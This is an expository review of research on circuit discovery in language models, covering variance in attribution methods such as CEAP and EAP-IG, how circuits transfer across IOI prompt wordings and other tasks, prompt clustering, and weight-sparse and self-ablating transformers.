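Overlap is lower for smaller circuits made of edges. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) split the prompts for a single template variant into two halves and searched each half for a circuit. The two circuits, each with 5% of the model's edges, had an overlap of 0.58. If the circuits were the same size, each lacked about 27% of the other's edges.

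Some of this variation comes from the scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variance. The circuit can change with a new sample (resampling variance) or with new wording (rephrasing variance), and a single circuit's faithfulness can vary from prompt to prompt (sample-wise variance). They developed conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP) to reduce resampling variance.

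EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step, then adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1. CEAP gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8, which is higher because most of the activation's change happens where the gradient is 2.

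Wu and colleagues prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's scores rank the branches in the same order as real patching, while EAP-IG's scores may not. The proof covers only such sums, and a transformer also combines its signals in other ways. They also tested both methods on three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement), drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task. In versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, CEAP's circuits overlapped from sample to sample at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

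Sample-wise variance is less worrying. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had a faithfulness 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, while a larger circuit was about 80 away. Faithfulness still varied greatly when Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, which removed any influence from the other prompts. The extreme values came mostly from prompts on which the full model's response was close to zero, the same problem that Miller and colleagues had found with percentages of logit difference. The gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts when Wu and colleagues measured it without dividing by the model's response.

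### Six ways to write an IOI prompt

To test changes in wording, Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of the IOI task:

| Version | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object first | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary |
| Subject first | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…" | Mary |
| Passive | "…John was given drink by" | Mary |
| Letters | "…Person X gave a drink to Person" | Y |
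| Three people | "When Mary, John, and Sam went…, John and Mary gave a drink to" | Sam |
| Extra sentence | "…Mary was talking on the phone. John gave a drink to" | Mary |

A seventh set, called "names" below, mixes the first two versions. For each set, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 new ones. They used the *MIB* benchmark's measure of faithfulness, on which the full model scores 1. In most of the corrupted prompts, a random name replaces the second mention of the repeated name.

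The table shows some of the results for GPT-2 Small with EAP-IG. Each circuit keeps 5% of the edges (about 1,600), several times as many as most published IOI circuits contain.

| Circuit found on | Tested on names | Letters | Three people | Extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Three people | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
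| Extra sentence | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Subject first | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The names circuit's score drops from 0.73 on new prompts of the same kind to 0.42 on prompts with three people. GPT-2 Small answers only 61% of the three-person prompts correctly, so part of the drop may be due to the harder task.

In the last row, the circuit found on subject-first prompts did better on three of the four test sets than the circuit found on each set's own prompts. A low score on new wording can therefore mean that the search found a poor circuit, not that the model switches to a different mechanism.

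The most consistent failures came from replacing names with letters. In all three models, the names circuit did worse on letters than the letters circuit did, and the reverse was also true:

| Model and search | Names circuit on letters | Letters circuit on letters | Letters circuit on names | Names circuit on names | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
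| GPT-2 Small, edge patching | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.94 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, EAP-IG | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, EAP-IG | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

The second row comes from patching each edge directly, so errors in the gradient estimates can't explain the failure. The overlaps are also well below the 0.58 for two halves of one set. Changing word order or voice lowered scores much less on Llama, where every circuit found on the active or passive versions scored between 0.85 and 1.02 on all of those versions. Adding a third person lowered scores more than switching to letters did, but only in one direction. Llama's names circuit scored 0.57 on three-person prompts, while the three-person circuit scored 0.98 on both three-person and names prompts.

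### Transfer on other tasks

Rai and colleagues also varied arithmetic problems, repeated sequences, and an entity-binding task in which the model reads a list of objects in boxes and says what one box contains. Across 136 pairs of versions, each circuit worked on the other's prompts in 43 cases, only one of the two did in 86, and neither did in seven. For repeated sequences, the circuits in every pair transferred in both directions, so a change in the prompt doesn't always produce a different circuit.

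Transfer between two sets of prompts can differ greatly depending on the direction. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. The circuit for the eighth box scored 1.22 on questions about the first.

Rai and colleagues treat only the seven two-way failures as strong evidence of different mechanisms, but some of those are doubtful too. They count a transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit scores lower than the dedicated one by more than a noise threshold, which they estimate by resampling the test prompts. On questions about the third box in Qwen, the dedicated circuit scored 1.08 and the borrowed one 0.96. This counts as a failure, although 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1. For the fourth box, the shortfall was 5.9 points, just above the threshold of 5.3. The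 threshold also doesn't account for how much the score would change if the search ran again on new prompts and returned a different circuit. The failures between names and letters are more convincing because they appear in three models.

Rai and colleagues also tried circuits of other sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. On IOI, small circuits scored differently on different wordings. Some scores fell far below the score on the original wording, others stayed close to it or exceeded it, and the wording change that lowered the score most differed between models. The gaps must disappear when the circuit includes every edge, because it is then the full model. A researcher can therefore make a circuit more robust to rewording by adding edges, but this may simply add the parts that the model uses for the other wordings.

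### Overlap between templates

Wu and colleagues addressed the same question by measuring how much circuits overlap. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts drawn from several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped a good deal within each group but almost not at all between them. Circuits also differed by template on IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

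The overlap within groups is a useful control because it shows that the method can find similar circuits for different prompts. The near-zero overlap between groups isn't comparable with the much higher overlaps Rai and colleagues found, because they averaged scores over hundreds of prompts and kept 5% of the edges.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. If so, editing a circuit to change a model's behaviour could have unexpected results on unfamiliar wording. In one example, they took a circuit from one prompt and patched it in another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

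Circuits found on a few templates may not cover others, but a large set of templates may need only a few circuits. The subject–verb templates formed only two clear groups, and many of Rai and colleagues' circuits worked on more than one version.

A small test in CircuitKIT suggests the opposite. Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its patching score changed by exactly 0.00 when they paraphrased the prompts. But the circuit kept 256 of 364 nodes, and the test excluded paraphrases that changed a prompt's length. They also warn that their automatic rewriting may find nothing to change in safety-related prompts, which could explain the unchanged score.

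### One circuit for several mechanisms

A simple response to these failures is to search on a mixture of wordings. Rai and colleagues show why the resulting circuit can be misleading. They mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks in equal numbers and ran EAP-IG on the mixture. For arithmetic and entity binding in Llama, the faithfulness scores were:

| Circuit found on | Arithmetic | Entity binding |
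|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is at least as faithful on each task as the circuit dedicated to that task, and has no more edges. About 28% of its edges were in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one and 2% in neither. It is two largely separate circuits joined, which cannot be seen from its faithfulness scores. A circuit found on two wordings of one task could also be two separate circuits joined.

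Mixing doesn't always work this way. With ordinary EAP instead of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching. For each prompt, their method scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring edges, up to 99% of the total score. It then compresses each prompt's list of edges to 20 numbers and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar lists. Finally, an ordinary search finds one circuit per group.

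When prompts from different tasks were mixed, the method formed groups that each contained prompts from a single task. Within tasks, it separated the versions in all seven pairs where each version's circuit failed on the other. In four of those pairs, the groups' circuits also clearly worked on different versions, while random groups produced any such difference in only two. On the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

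Within a task, the automatic rule for choosing the number of groups produced too many groups, so Rai and colleagues set it to the known number of versions. A researcher with unlabelled prompts wouldn't know that number. It is also unclear how to assign a new prompt to a group, or what to do with a group that has no obvious description.

### Models trained with few weights or active units

Another approach is to train models to have simpler circuits. Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of the weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. To find a circuit, they froze the model and learned a mask over very small nodes, such as single neurons and attention channels, replacing each removed node with its average activation. They looked for the smallest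 circuit that still reached a set level of performance on a simple Python task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predicted text equally well. A model of a given size, though, gets worse at predicting text as more of its weights are zero. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

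Wu and colleagues used these models to test whether sparsity forces a model to use one circuit for every template. They ran CEAP on two coding tasks, one about quotation marks and one about choosing between "else" and "elif". Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but on the quotation-mark task, this increase was similar to the increase in overlap between circuits for the two tasks. Sparser models may reuse the same components for everything, and with fewer working connections to choose from, unrelated circuits will also overlap more by chance. The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result because each of those circuits can still be small.

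*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), by Jeremias Ferrao and colleagues, restricts activity instead of weights. During training, only the most strongly selected neurons and attention units stay on for each input. In small models trained on simple children's stories, this made circuits more localised and language modelling only slightly worse, although overall activity became less sparse. As with sparse weights, a more compact circuit could still change with the prompt's wording.

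### Learned masks

The overlap and transfer results in the three 2026 studies all come from attribution methods, except for Rai and colleagues' edge-patching tests on GPT-2 Small. CircuitKIT includes a method that learns masks, but Seth and colleagues measured stability across samples and models only for EAP-IG. None of the three studies tests Edge Pruning or DiscoGP.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran the most similar test of a learned edge mask, comparing CodeLlama-13B's circuit for prompts with instructions to its circuit for prompts with solved examples. On prompts with solved examples, the instruction circuit was 12.75 percentage points less accurate than the solved-example circuit. On prompts with instructions, the solved-example circuit was only 3.5 points less accurate than the instruction circuit. This resembles the uneven transfer that Rai and colleagues found, but it comes from one task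 and one pair of training runs.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning's IOI circuits on new prompts from the same 30-template dataset, so their results show that the circuits work on new examples but don't show whether they work on new wording. DiscoGP, which masks weights as well as edges, was less accurate on new facts, which shows that a mask can fail even when the kind of question stays the same.

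Mask learning may also combine separate mechanisms into one circuit. It minimises the average loss over the training prompts, so if a model uses different edges for two templates, the best mask for a mixture of them may contain both sets. A direct test would be to train several masks with different seeds on each of Rai and colleagues' IOI versions, and check whether masks from different versions differ more than masks from the same version.
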